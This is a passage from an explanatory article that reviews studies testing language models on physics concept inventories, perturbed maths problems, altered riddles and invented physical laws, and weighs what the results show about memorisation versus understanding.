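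The box question went less well. Before trying to solve it, GPT-4o translated it from Somali back into English and changed the "horizontal floor" to a "smooth horizontal floor". In textbook language, smooth means frictionless, and a box under a steady push on a frictionless floor would speed up instead of moving at constant speed. GPT-4o answered incorrectly and did not point out the contradiction. Babayeva and colleagues speculate that it added the word because it had seen so many problems with smooth floors.

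On the English test, GPT-4o also did poorly on questions that depend on a picture. Nineteen of the 30 questions have no picture or can be answered without it, and GPT-4o got all of them right on all five attempts. It scored only 38% on the other eleven, for an overall score of 77%. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to write long reasoning before it answers, scored 56% on those eleven and 84% overall. A model that had simply memorized the answer key would have done equally well on both groups of questions. But contamination could still have contributed to the perfect scores on the nineteen, since a model trained on many written discussions of a question has most of what it needs to answer it in words.

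### An inventory the models had not seen

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using a test that was not online. The Classical Relativity Concept Inventory has 21 questions about how the same motion looks to observers moving relative to one another, including observers accelerating or falling. A group at the University of Trento developed it through interviews, expert review, pilot studies and statistical checks, and gave it to 267 first-year physics students. Their paper on it came out in early 2026, after the training data cutoffs of all the tested models.

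Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave each question 30 times to each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper version. Each model saw an image of the question, as a student would on paper, and had to describe the picture, reason through the physics and then choose a letter. The researchers read all 1,890 responses, including the correct ones, and judged whether the description and the physics were each right, and whether the chosen letter followed from the reasoning.

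The main test put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage because its extended reasoning was off, while the Gemini models had theirs on. The researchers wanted to fix the randomness in each model's answers, and OpenAI allows this for GPT-5.2 only with reasoning off. They therefore tested GPT-5.2 again with reasoning set to medium and to high. The table gives the result for the high setting, and the medium result was a point lower.

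| Test-taker | Average score | Questions always answered correctly | Questions below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 86% | 11 | 2 |
| Students (267) | 62% | 0 | 7 |

Memorised answers can't explain these scores. On questions that students found hard, all three models did better on average than students taking a physics degree. One question asks how a pendulum with a rigid rod moves once the whole apparatus is in free fall, as seen by someone falling with it. Relative to that observer, gravity has no effect, so only the rod pulls on the bob. The pull is always at right angles to the motion, so the bob goes round in a circle at constant speed. Only 31% of the students chose this answer, while both Gemini models chose it every time.

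GPT-5.2 chose it 60% of the time with reasoning off. In the other attempts it wrote that the bob would move in a straight line, then chose "parabolic motion" as "the closest description". The inventory's options come from student mistakes, and apparently none matched this mistake. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 got the question right every time.

Correct answers sometimes came with incorrect explanations, which grading only the chosen option would miss. In a question about liquid in a container sliding down a frictionless slope, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 attempts and still chose the right option every time, because its mistake affected only one of the wrong options. When the slope had friction, GPT-5.2 chose the right answer once, after arguing that the liquid's surface would tilt more steeply than the slope, which is physically impossible.

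A single word could also mislead a model. The English version of the first question initially described a reference frame as "comoving", a term from Einstein's relativity that the Italian original does not use. GPT-5.2 got the question wrong in 97% of attempts, although 87% of students got it right. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", GPT-5.2 got it right 80% of the time. The reported scores use the new wording.

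### The drone and the boat

GPT-5.2 failed one question on all 30 attempts. In the question, Roberto sits on a bridge and watches Alice pass by in a boat that travels along the river at constant speed. At that moment a drone leaves point P on one bank and flies at constant speed to point Q on the other. Is the drone's speed relative to Alice greater than, equal to or less than its speed relative to Roberto, or is it impossible to say without knowing the speeds?

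In the picture, the drone flies straight across the river, at right angles to the boat's path. Its velocity relative to Alice is its own velocity minus the boat's. If the drone flies across at 4 metres per second and the boat moves along the river at 3, then Alice sees the drone move across at 4 and backwards at 3. By Pythagoras's theorem, its speed relative to her is √(4² + 3²), or 5 metres per second. The backward motion increases the total speed whatever the two speeds are, so the answer is always "greater", which about 84% of the students chose.

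GPT-5.2 always answered that it was impossible to say. According to Tufino and colleagues, it described the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction. If the drone did fly that way, the answer would be correct. Suppose the drone flies at 4 metres per second, at 45 degrees to the bank and partly in the boat's direction. If the boat moves at 3 metres per second, it nearly matches the drone's speed along the river, and Alice sees the drone move at only 2.8 metres per second. If the boat moves at 10, she sees the drone move at 7.7. Whether the drone is faster or slower relative to Alice therefore depends on the speeds.

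The researchers classified all 30 errors as misreadings of the picture followed by correct physics. Extended reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.2 got the question right in only two of 30 attempts at the medium setting and four at the high one. That fits their explanation, because more reasoning about a misread picture won't correct the misreading. Adding the words "straight across the river" to the question would test this explanation directly.

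The same explanation fits most of the other failures, but not all of them. On three questions, GPT-5.2's main problem was the physics itself, and these questions account for about a fifth of the marks it lost with reasoning off. With reasoning on, its scores on them rose to between 93% and 100%. But on the question about the liquid in the container with friction, no model scored above 57%, and GPT-5.2 scored 13% even with high reasoning. Tufino and colleagues caution that their classification covers only what the models wrote.

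When a model was wrong, it tended to choose the same wrong option repeatedly, whereas the students spread their wrong answers across several. Some of this difference comes from the design of the comparison. Thirty attempts by one model are more like one student taking the test 30 times than 30 students each taking it once, and one student would probably be fairly consistent too.

### Textbook problems, with and without pictures

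Conventional problems show a similar split between words and pictures. Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini 1,203 end-of-chapter problems from *Fundamentals of Physics*, the textbook that supplied the cards for the sorting experiment in Pittsburgh. The model tried each problem five times. GPT-5 marked the answers against the book's, and the researchers found 14 mistakes in the 600 marks they checked.

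The model solved 96% of the text-only problems and 79% of those with images. In the chapter on motion along a straight line, it solved every text-only problem on every attempt but only 46% of the problems with images. It also did worse on problems the textbook rates as harder, solving 94% of the easy ones, 88% of the medium ones and 84% of the hard ones. Bralin and Rebello did not account for images when they analyzed difficulty, so images may explain some of that decline if the harder problems have more of them.

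The 96% is weak evidence of understanding because the problems are conventional ones from a textbook used for decades, and contamination is at least as likely here as with the Force Concept Inventory.

A model's answer can be more informative when it misreads a picture. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 problems that could not be solved without a diagram. In one, a horizontal force pushes on an object on a slope. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not identify the force as horizontal, they treated it as acting along the slope, as it does in many textbook problems. On a 30-degree slope, a horizontal push of 100 newtons supplies only 87 newtons along the slope and also presses the object into the surface with 50 newtons, which increases the friction. The models used the standard case in place of the information they had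 missed, much like a student who answers mg for the marble.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, mostly read the diagrams correctly. Gemini 3 Pro got full marks on all the mechanics and electromagnetism problems, but it was right about the drone and the boat only 40% of the time. A good score on one set of diagrams therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

### Whether models show the students' gap

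Mazur's students did better on a conventional circuit problem than on a conceptual question about circuits. Models do not show a clear gap like this when the questions are in words. GPT-4o got a perfect score on the conceptual questions in the Force Concept Inventory that can be answered without a picture, and o4-mini solved nearly all the textbook problems without pictures. Both models did much worse on questions with pictures. But the two models took different tests, and both tests were probably contaminated. A cleaner comparison would give one model pairs of new questions on the same concept, one conventional and one conceptual, either both with the same kind of picture or both without.

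GPT-5.2 described the picture of the pendulum correctly but still made mistakes about the pendulum. Those mistakes disappeared with reasoning on, which hints that the gap depends on how long a model reasons. Short answers may rely more on a model's first associations with the question, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

Later models are stronger. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026) had experts re-examine several physics benchmarks on which the best models still seemed to struggle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, had scored only 47% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The study found that the best models solve a broad range of well-defined problems, of the kind found in university problem sets, with near-perfect accuracy. It traced the remaining errors to faulty benchmark questions and grading.

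Newer models do not improve evenly across questions, however. Tufino and colleagues found that between Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores rose from 13% to 100% on one question but fell from 40% to 17% on the drone question.

As Tufino and colleagues point out, the physics in their inventory is also standard textbook material, and only the scenarios, pictures and wrong options are new. A model that has read thousands of problems about boats crossing rivers could have a template that fits the drone question, even if it has never seen that question.

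## Altered problems that look like familiar ones

A tester can find out whether a solver relies on a template by slightly changing a problem the solver knows well so that the usual procedure gives the wrong answer. Psychologists used this test on people long before anyone used it on machines.

### Water jars and the captain's age

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a series of experiments on measuring water. In one problem, the solver has three jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts and must measure exactly 100 quarts. The solver fills the largest jar, then pours from it to fill the 21-quart jar once and the 3-quart jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 quarts. Luchins's participants solved several problems in a row by the same method, filling the second jar and then taking away the first jar once and the third jar twice.

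He then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and asked for 20. The recipe still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is quicker to fill the 23-quart jar and pour off 3. Most participants used the long recipe. In another problem the jars held 28, 76 and 3 quarts and the target was 25. Here the recipe gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives 25. Many participants failed to solve it.

Luchins also tested people who had not done the practice problems. Nearly all of them found the short methods, and few had trouble with the 25-quart problem, so the practice must have caused the other participants' failures. Luchins called the effect *Einstellung*, a German word for a mental set. The practised participants could subtract 3 from 28, but they used the procedure they had learned before looking closely at the numbers.

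Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble gave primary-school children a problem that has no answer. A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain? Of 97 pupils, 76 calculated an age from the numbers, for example by adding them to get 36.

The children may not have believed that the captain was 36. Every problem they had met at school had an answer, and the answer nearly always came from the numbers on the page. The French mathematics educator Guy Brousseau called unwritten rules like these the "didactic contract" between teacher and pupil. A child who follows the contract may know that sheep have nothing to do with a captain's age. So the result is good evidence that the children did not check whether the procedure fitted the question, but weaker evidence that they could not.

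Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports a comparable test of four language models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test altered school arithmetic problems so that they had no answer, and a model scored full marks if it pointed this out or asked for what was missing. All four did well when the problem left out essential information, as the captain's problem does. They did badly when the problem had an impossible premise, and tended to calculate an answer without objecting. An invented example of such a premise is a baker who has 12 eggs and uses 15 of them.

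### Simple and hard edits

Researchers call a small edit to a known problem a perturbation. After a simple perturbation, such as dropping the marble from two metres instead of one, the original method still works. A hard perturbation, such as replacing the book resting on the desk with a marble at the bottom of its bounce, makes that method invalid.

A solver that has memorised the answers will fail after either kind of edit. A solver that has learned a template can still solve the problem after a simple edit, because the procedure works with new numbers, but will fail after a hard one. A solver with conceptual understanding should handle both, as long as the edited problem is no harder than the original.

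The best-known early test of language models on altered problems is GSM-Symbolic, published in 2024 by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They made many versions of 100 school word problems by changing the names and numbers, and most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions. The researchers also tried adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. According to Golsefid, adding one such clause could cut accuracy by up to 65%.

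Critics objected that chance could explain many of the smaller drops. A model that can solve 80% of such problems will usually score anywhere from 72 to 88 on a set of 100, so a fall of three or four points between two sets means little. They also noted that some of the new versions contained larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. Neither objection explains the biggest drops seen when an irrelevant clause was added. But a number in a school problem nearly always matters, so a solver that subtracts the five kiwis may be following the same unwritten rule as the children in Grenoble.

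This weakness has since shrunk in stronger models. Golsefid tested four models on the same 100 problems, edited in six ways that leave the answer unchanged, such as rewording them, adding spelling mistakes or inserting irrelevant sentences. A model "collapsed" if an edit brought its accuracy below 80% of its score on the unedited problems. GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the problems contained extra material, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. All four models collapsed when the added text contradicted the task, for instance by telling them to ignore it. That result depends more on which instruction a model follows than on whether it understands arithmetic.

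### Competition problems edited both ways

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve PhD students make both kinds of edit to each of the hardest problems in MATH, a widely used collection from American high-school competitions. The students changed as little of the text as they could. The simple edit had to leave the original method valid, and the hard edit had to make it fail. Both had to change the answer, so that a memorised one would be wrong. After checks, 279 problems remained, each in its original, simple and hard versions. The researchers tested 18 models without letting them run code, because a program could solve many of the problems by trying every possibility.

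| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21% | 8% | 6% |

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, is an example of memorisation. Some of the 279 problems came from the part of MATH that developers use for training, and the rest from the part reserved for testing. MetaMath solved 32% of the original training problems but only 5% of the original test problems. After simple edits to the problems, it solved about 7% of each group.

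o1-mini scored about the same after simple edits as before, so it was not reciting answers. Its drop came entirely from the hard edits, as one would expect of a solver with templates.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table, and a random draw picks three presenters from among them. The solver has to work out how likely it is that the presenters' seats are consecutive. There are 120 possible groups of three. Ten of them are in consecutive seats, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

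In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order. The first and second presenters must be neighbours, and so must the second and third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, which has a probability of 1/12, but now the second presenter must also sit in the middle. Each of the three is equally likely to be in the middle, so the probability is 1/12 × 1/3, or 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly wrote that each pair had to sit together, but concluded that all three must be in consecutive seats and answered 1/12. It had treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and followed the old solution. A single published example can make a model's habit look more fixed than it is. When the researchers gave the model the problem 20 times, it was right 10 times, and they attributed only about three of the ten mistakes to this confusion.

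In another example, the original problem asks for every whole number that satisfies an equation, and the hard version changes the equation and asks only for the smallest. The correct answer is 10. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but answered "10 and 13", giving every solution, as the original problem had asked.

The researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors on hard versions and attributed about 40% of them to this kind of memory, compared with 25% of a similar sample from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rest were ordinary mistakes, such as algebra slips or missed cases.

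### Whether the hard versions are just harder

A hard edit can lower a model's score even if the model does not rely on templates. Huang and colleagues required the hard versions to need deeper mathematics, so their editors often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for trial and error. A model that understands both versions will still fail the harder one more often, as a good student does. The 16-point drop therefore does not measure how much o1-mini relied on templates.

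The simple edits are a partial control. They show that unfamiliar numbers and wording did not hurt o1-mini's performance, but they keep the original method, so they can't show whether the hard versions are inherently harder. Luchins could show that his 25-quart problem was easy by giving it to people who hadn't done the practice problems. The same test isn't possible here, because there is no o1-mini that has never seen the originals.

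*Beyond Normalization* (2026) describes a tool for estimating difficulty directly, by predicting how often a model will solve a given problem. In most pairs, the tool rated the simple version easier than the hard one. This result fits the objection but can't settle it, because the tool learns from models' successes and failures. If templates mislead models on a problem, the tool should learn to rate that problem as hard.

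The inspection of errors is better evidence, though the sample is small. The researchers attributed eight of 20 errors, or 40%, to a remembered method. o1-mini failed 60 hard versions and 14 simple ones, so the hard edits led to 46 more failures. On 56 of the 60, it had solved the original, the simple version or both. If 40% of those 56 errors came from a remembered method, that is about 22, or roughly half of the extra failures. But eight out of 20 is consistent with a true share of about 20% to 65%, so remembered methods could account for anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters of the extra failures. The estimate also depends on how the researchers read the written solutions.

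Nine of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers matched the correct answer to the original problem. This is a stricter sign of template matching, since few ordinary slips would produce the same number. Counting only these answers gives a much lower figure, but it can miss cases where a model misapplies a method without reaching the original answer.

Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem with its solution before giving them the edited version, much as students in Morphew and Mestre's experiment watched a worked solution and then tried a problem with different objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 58% to 83% on the simple versions but only from 39% to 49% on the hard ones, where the example helped with 57 problems but apparently caused errors on 27 that the model had solved without it. For o1-mini, the example helped with 24 problems and caused errors on 24.

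Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since a model that solves the round-table problem half the time will often switch between right and wrong when asked twice. The example also helped Claude more than a worked solution to a random problem on the same topic did (49% against 41%), which suggests that part of the original solution is useful even when its method fails.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard versions of 20 problems whose original and simple versions it failed, so difficulty did not always match the editors' expectations. But the hard versions were harder on the whole, and MATH-Perturb does not establish precisely how much of the drop in accuracy that explains. A better test would use edits that make the problem easier but cause the familiar method to fail, as in Luchins's 25-quart problem.

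### Edits that make the problem easier

In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, a pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month, each new pair starts breeding a month after it is born, and the solver has to find the number of pairs after a given number of months. The counts run 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. If the first pair is permanently infertile, there is always just one pair.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models a puzzle of this kind. One model, without extended reasoning, answered that the population would stay constant. A model using extended reasoning interpreted "permanently infertile" as temporarily infertile and went back to the Fibonacci numbers. In another example, the prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and a model treated this statement as a typing error.

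Of the full test's 164 items, 80 are puzzles made trivial in this way, based on ten well-known ones, and 84 are competition problems with an unusual condition added. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 30% on the altered problems from the AIME, an American competition, and 73% on the originals. When Jang and colleagues counted only the attempts whose early reasoning reflected the stated conditions, its score rose only to 33%, so most of the failures came after the model had processed the condition.

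The added conditions may have made some competition problems harder or stranger, so the puzzles are better evidence against the objection about difficulty. The researchers compared each reasoning model with a version of it, or a related model, that answers without long reasoning.

| Developer | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen3-32B) | 68% | 37% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 73% | 53% |
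| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 54% | 51% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 66% | 66% |

Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did clearly worse with long reasoning, which is surprising for one-step puzzles. The longer reasoning gave them more chances to abandon a plain reading. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse, so long reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

When the researchers forced Qwen3-32B to stop reasoning early, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%, while its score on the originals fell from 73% to 29%. The long reasoning that misled it on the altered problems had helped it solve the originals. On the altered problems, hints that the problem contained no errors helped less than stopping the reasoning early.

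Treating an altered puzzle as a typing error is sometimes reasonable. People do make mistakes when they type out famous puzzles, and a careful reader might wonder whether a puzzle that contains its own answer was mistyped. But if the user meant what they wrote, the answer to the familiar version is still wrong.

This problem of interpretation is worse in *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), which altered 25 well-known logic puzzles to make 149 variants. Models solved nearly all the originals. Three people graded the answers to the variants, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%.

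In one original puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random and start walking. They avoid a collision only if all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise, which is two of eight equally likely cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the official answer is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. However, the variant's wording hardly makes sense, and one model's response explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

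The answer key is also debatable for a jug puzzle descended from the kind Luchins used. The target is four litres, and one of the jugs holds four litres. The key gives zero pours as the answer and marks one as wrong, although a solver might reasonably count filling the jug as a pour.

A third case is clearer. In the original riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that have not eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they have starved to death. In the variant, the lions have not eaten for three days, and the official answer is the fire because it is in a fireplace. All three companies' models still said that the lions would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone, which is false even if one disputes the official answer.

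Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that models do significantly worse than humans on the variants, but they report no human scores. Their human evaluators marked the models' answers and did not solve the puzzles themselves. The claim is plausible for the lion puzzle, but it is hard to guess how people would answer the ant puzzle.

### Riddles without the trick

People did take the test in *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026). The Princeton researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, because Monday comes after Sunday. Their version of the lion puzzle adds a door leading to an empty room, which avoids the dispute about the fireplace.

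Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. A hundred people answered six questions each, three of each type. The researchers accepted unexpected answers that made sense. They also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word, to see which riddles they had memorised.

| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals recited nearly word for word |
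|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| Average of all nine models | 85% | 51% | – |
| People | 51% | 81% | – |

People found the altered riddles much easier than the originals, so greater difficulty can't explain why the models did worse on them. In about 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models gave a clever reinterpretation when a literal answer was enough. A model that could recite a riddle more accurately was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve its altered version. Luchins found a similar effect in people, with practised jar problems instead of memorised riddles.

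But a model that has memorized the riddles can usually avoid this mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles from memory as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered ones right.

The comparison with people is uneven because the researchers left out the eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no stored answer to misapply. Luchins's practised participants did have one, and most of them misapplied it. A fairer comparison would test people who know the riddles by heart. Asking "How is this possible?" about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday also implies that something needs explaining, and a model trained on thousands of riddles may be more likely to look for a trick than a person who has seen a few. Still, the people answered the same questions, and most of them gave the literal answer.

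### How much of the gap remains

MATH-Perturb tested models from 2024, and the two puzzle studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. By late 2025, the best models scored almost as well on altered competition problems as on the originals. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote problems from two competitions to make them harder. GPT-5 fell from 93% to 87% on the 30 AIME problems, a difference of two problems, and scored 100% on both versions of the easier set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score did not drop on either set. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an older and much smaller model, fell from 60% to 33% on the easier set. *RIDE* used GPT-5 to discard faulty questions, which may have favoured that model, and the old method may still work on the rewritten problems. But if the best models had depended heavily on the original wording, these scores would have dropped further.

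In 2026, two of the three leading models tested still had a large gap on riddles. GPT-5.4 lost 43 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 63, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10. Newer models have since replaced all three. The size of the gap also depends on how researchers choose questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a collection of everyday trick questions, kept the ones that models got wrong, so its failure rates do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Fascendini and colleagues built their pairs from riddles they found online, so their scores are a fairer estimate, but only for riddles.

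The researchers report that no model in the riddle test used extended reasoning, and each had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. More time might help GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 notice that the trick has been removed. Results from the earlier puzzle studies are mixed. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, the models with extended reasoning beat their counterparts by 8 to 30 points, while in the study by Jang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more likely to reason their way back to the familiar puzzle.

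## Tests in worlds with different physical laws

A tester can change the laws that every question in a subject depends on, rather than editing one question at a time. If a steady push produced a steady speed instead of a steady acceleration, most worked solutions in a mechanics textbook would be wrong, and a solver would have to reason from the new law. Researchers call such tests *counterfactual tasks*. The tester either states the changed rule and asks what follows from it, or gives only observations and asks the solver to find the rule. Contamination matters less here than in an ordinary exam, because most of the textbook answers a model has memorised would be wrong under the new law.

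### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and three other models eleven familiar tasks and altered versions of each. For example, knights and bishops swapped starting squares in chess, and a programming language numbered list items from one instead of zero.

The altered arithmetic used base 9, which has no digit 9 and in which the left-hand digit of a two-digit number counts nines instead of tens. The sum 35 + 48 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, because 5 + 8 makes thirteen, which is one nine and four, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1. GPT-4, working step by step, solved 98% of two-digit additions in base 10 and 39% in base 9. It mostly understood the notation, since it could name the number after a given one in base 9 90% of the time.

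GPT-4 did better in base 8 (60%) and base 16 (74%) than in base 9, although 9 is closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so the training data probably contains more examples of them, which suggests that the scores depended partly on how often each base appeared in training. When the prompt included sixteen worked examples, the score in base 9 rose to 88%.

Wu and colleagues concluded that the models combined some transferable reasoning with procedures tied to the usual conditions. They didn't test people, but they guessed that people would also do worse when short of time, though not necessarily with plenty of time to reason and revise. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

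### Three worlds and four stages

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, applied the idea to mechanics. In one world, force is proportional to velocity (F = mv) instead of acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. Modern textbooks mostly present this theory as wrong. In the third, called Decay World, every directly measurable quantity in a closed system loses 1% of its value each second, even in a vacuum without friction.

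The models had to work out these rules from ten or twelve observations in everyday language. In the F = mv world, for example, a block moves at its full pace the instant a steady pull begins and halts the instant the pull ends. Each run had four stages:

1. Induction: propose the smallest set of rules that explains all the observations.
2. Formulation: rewrite the rules so that someone else could apply them.
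3. Prediction: use the rules to say what happens in new situations.
4. Review: look for mistakes in the earlier answers.

Each stage ran in a new session that received only the text of the model's earlier answers. In the first stage, the models could not use certain terms from modern physics, such as "acceleration", even to say that they did not apply.

### A race between two blocks

In one of the prediction questions, two blocks, one twice as heavy as the other, race over the same distance under the same push. Suppose they weigh 2 and 4 kilograms, the distance is 90 metres and the push has a strength of 6 in suitable units.

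In the F = mv world, speed is the push divided by the mass, so the lighter block moves at 3 metres per second and takes 30 seconds. The heavier one moves at 1.5 metres per second and takes 60 seconds, twice as long. In Newton's world, the push accelerates the blocks at 3 and 1.5 metres per second squared. Starting from rest, a block with acceleration a takes √(2 × 90 ÷ a) seconds, which is 7.7 seconds for the lighter block and 11.0 for the heavier one, or 1.4 times as long.

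The lighter block wins the race under both laws, so naming the winner doesn't show which law a solver used. The ratio of the blocks' times does, and so do the answers to two other questions.

| Question | F = mv | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| How many times as long does the heavier block take? | 2 | 1.4 |
| How many times as far does a steadily pushed block go in 20 seconds as in 10? | 2 | 4 |
| How many times as long does a stone take to fall from a tower twice as tall? | 2 | 1.4 |

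### What the models got right and wrong

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every world five times. A run passed only if the induction, the formulation and every prediction passed. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised, without repetition and with links between them. The table shows how many of the 15 runs in each world met each requirement.

| World | Induction | Formulation | All predictions | Organisation | Whole run |
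|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 11 | 10 | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| Aristotle | 10 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Decay World | 7 | 4 | 1 | not scored | 0 |

Only 6 of 15 runs passed in the F = mv world, but 14 made every prediction correctly. GPT-5.5 passed induction, formulation and prediction in all five of its runs but failed three overall because its rules were badly organised. According to Zhang, Gemini reverted to F = ma in four of its five inductions. Yet it made every prediction correctly in three of those runs, which is hard to do from F = ma. A single banned word or missing rule was enough to fail the induction stage, so some of these failures may be weak evidence of whether the model had grasped the law.

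Some of the Aristotelian marking is also debatable. One question is about a feather released in a chamber with no air. The official answer is that this cannot happen, because Aristotle's theory does not allow a vacuum. But none of the twelve observations involves a vacuum. They do show that a pebble falls faster through air than through honey, so a careful solver might expect a feather to fall even faster in a vacuum. One Claude run that had passed both earlier stages predicted that the feather would fall straight down, and Zhang counted this as a leak from modern physics.

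In Decay World, the models' numerical predictions always had the right direction of change but often had the wrong ratio. In one question, a flywheel spinning at 200 radians per second should slow to 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 73, after 100 seconds. A solver trained in physics may instead assume that the flywheel's energy decays by 1% a second. Because its speed depends on the square root of its energy, the speed would then fall by only about 0.5% a second, and the answer would be 121. The observations rule this out because they include a spinning top that slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds, whereas the energy assumption would leave it at 78.

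Of the 60 numerical predictions in Decay World, 37 were right, 23 had the right direction but the wrong ratio, and none had the wrong direction. Zhang reports that the most common error was treating energy as the decaying quantity. A model could get every direction right by noticing only that everything shrinks, but the result does show that the models were not simply reciting textbook physics, in which an ideal flywheel would keep spinning at 200. The combination of right direction and wrong ratio appeared only in this world. In the F = mv world, none of the 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction with Newton's ratio.

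Some of the 23 wrong ratios may have followed correctly from faulty rules. The model made its predictions in a session where it had only its own formulation to work from, and 11 of the 15 formulations had failed. However, three runs passed both induction and formulation and still got at least one prediction wrong, so faulty rules don't explain all the errors.

The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. Across the three worlds, 30 runs contained a failure in the first three stages, and the model reported no errors when it reviewed 22 of them. According to Zhang, the review session received the model's earlier answers but not the observations. The model could therefore look for contradictions and bad arithmetic, but it could not check its rules against the evidence.

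### How much weight the scores can bear

The scores are imprecise because there were so few runs. Zero passes in 15 is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 20%. Zhang presents the results as descriptions of these runs, not as estimates for the models in general.

Requiring every stage to pass also lowers the scores. Each numerical prediction in Decay World was right 62% of the time. If the four predictions in a run were independent, all four would be right in only about 14% of runs, or two in 15, even if the model made no other mistakes. The score of zero therefore reflects the strict standard as well as real errors.

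Two AI judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, scored every stage, so two of the three tested models had a judge from their own family. A human reviewer decided the cases where the judges disagreed. The Claude judge matched the reviewer's verdict in 3 of 17 such cases in the Aristotelian world and 10 of 12 in the F = mv world. No human checked the cases where the judges agreed, so any mistake they shared would have stood. The numerical predictions are the most reliable evidence because Zhang had fixed the acceptable range for each answer in advance.

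No people took the test. A human comparison would be especially useful because many students believe before learning mechanics that a steady push produces a steady speed and that heavier things fall faster. A fair comparison would need both people with no training in physics, who might do well in the F = mv world because of a misconception, and physicists, who might slip back into using Newton's laws.

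### Missing understanding or interference

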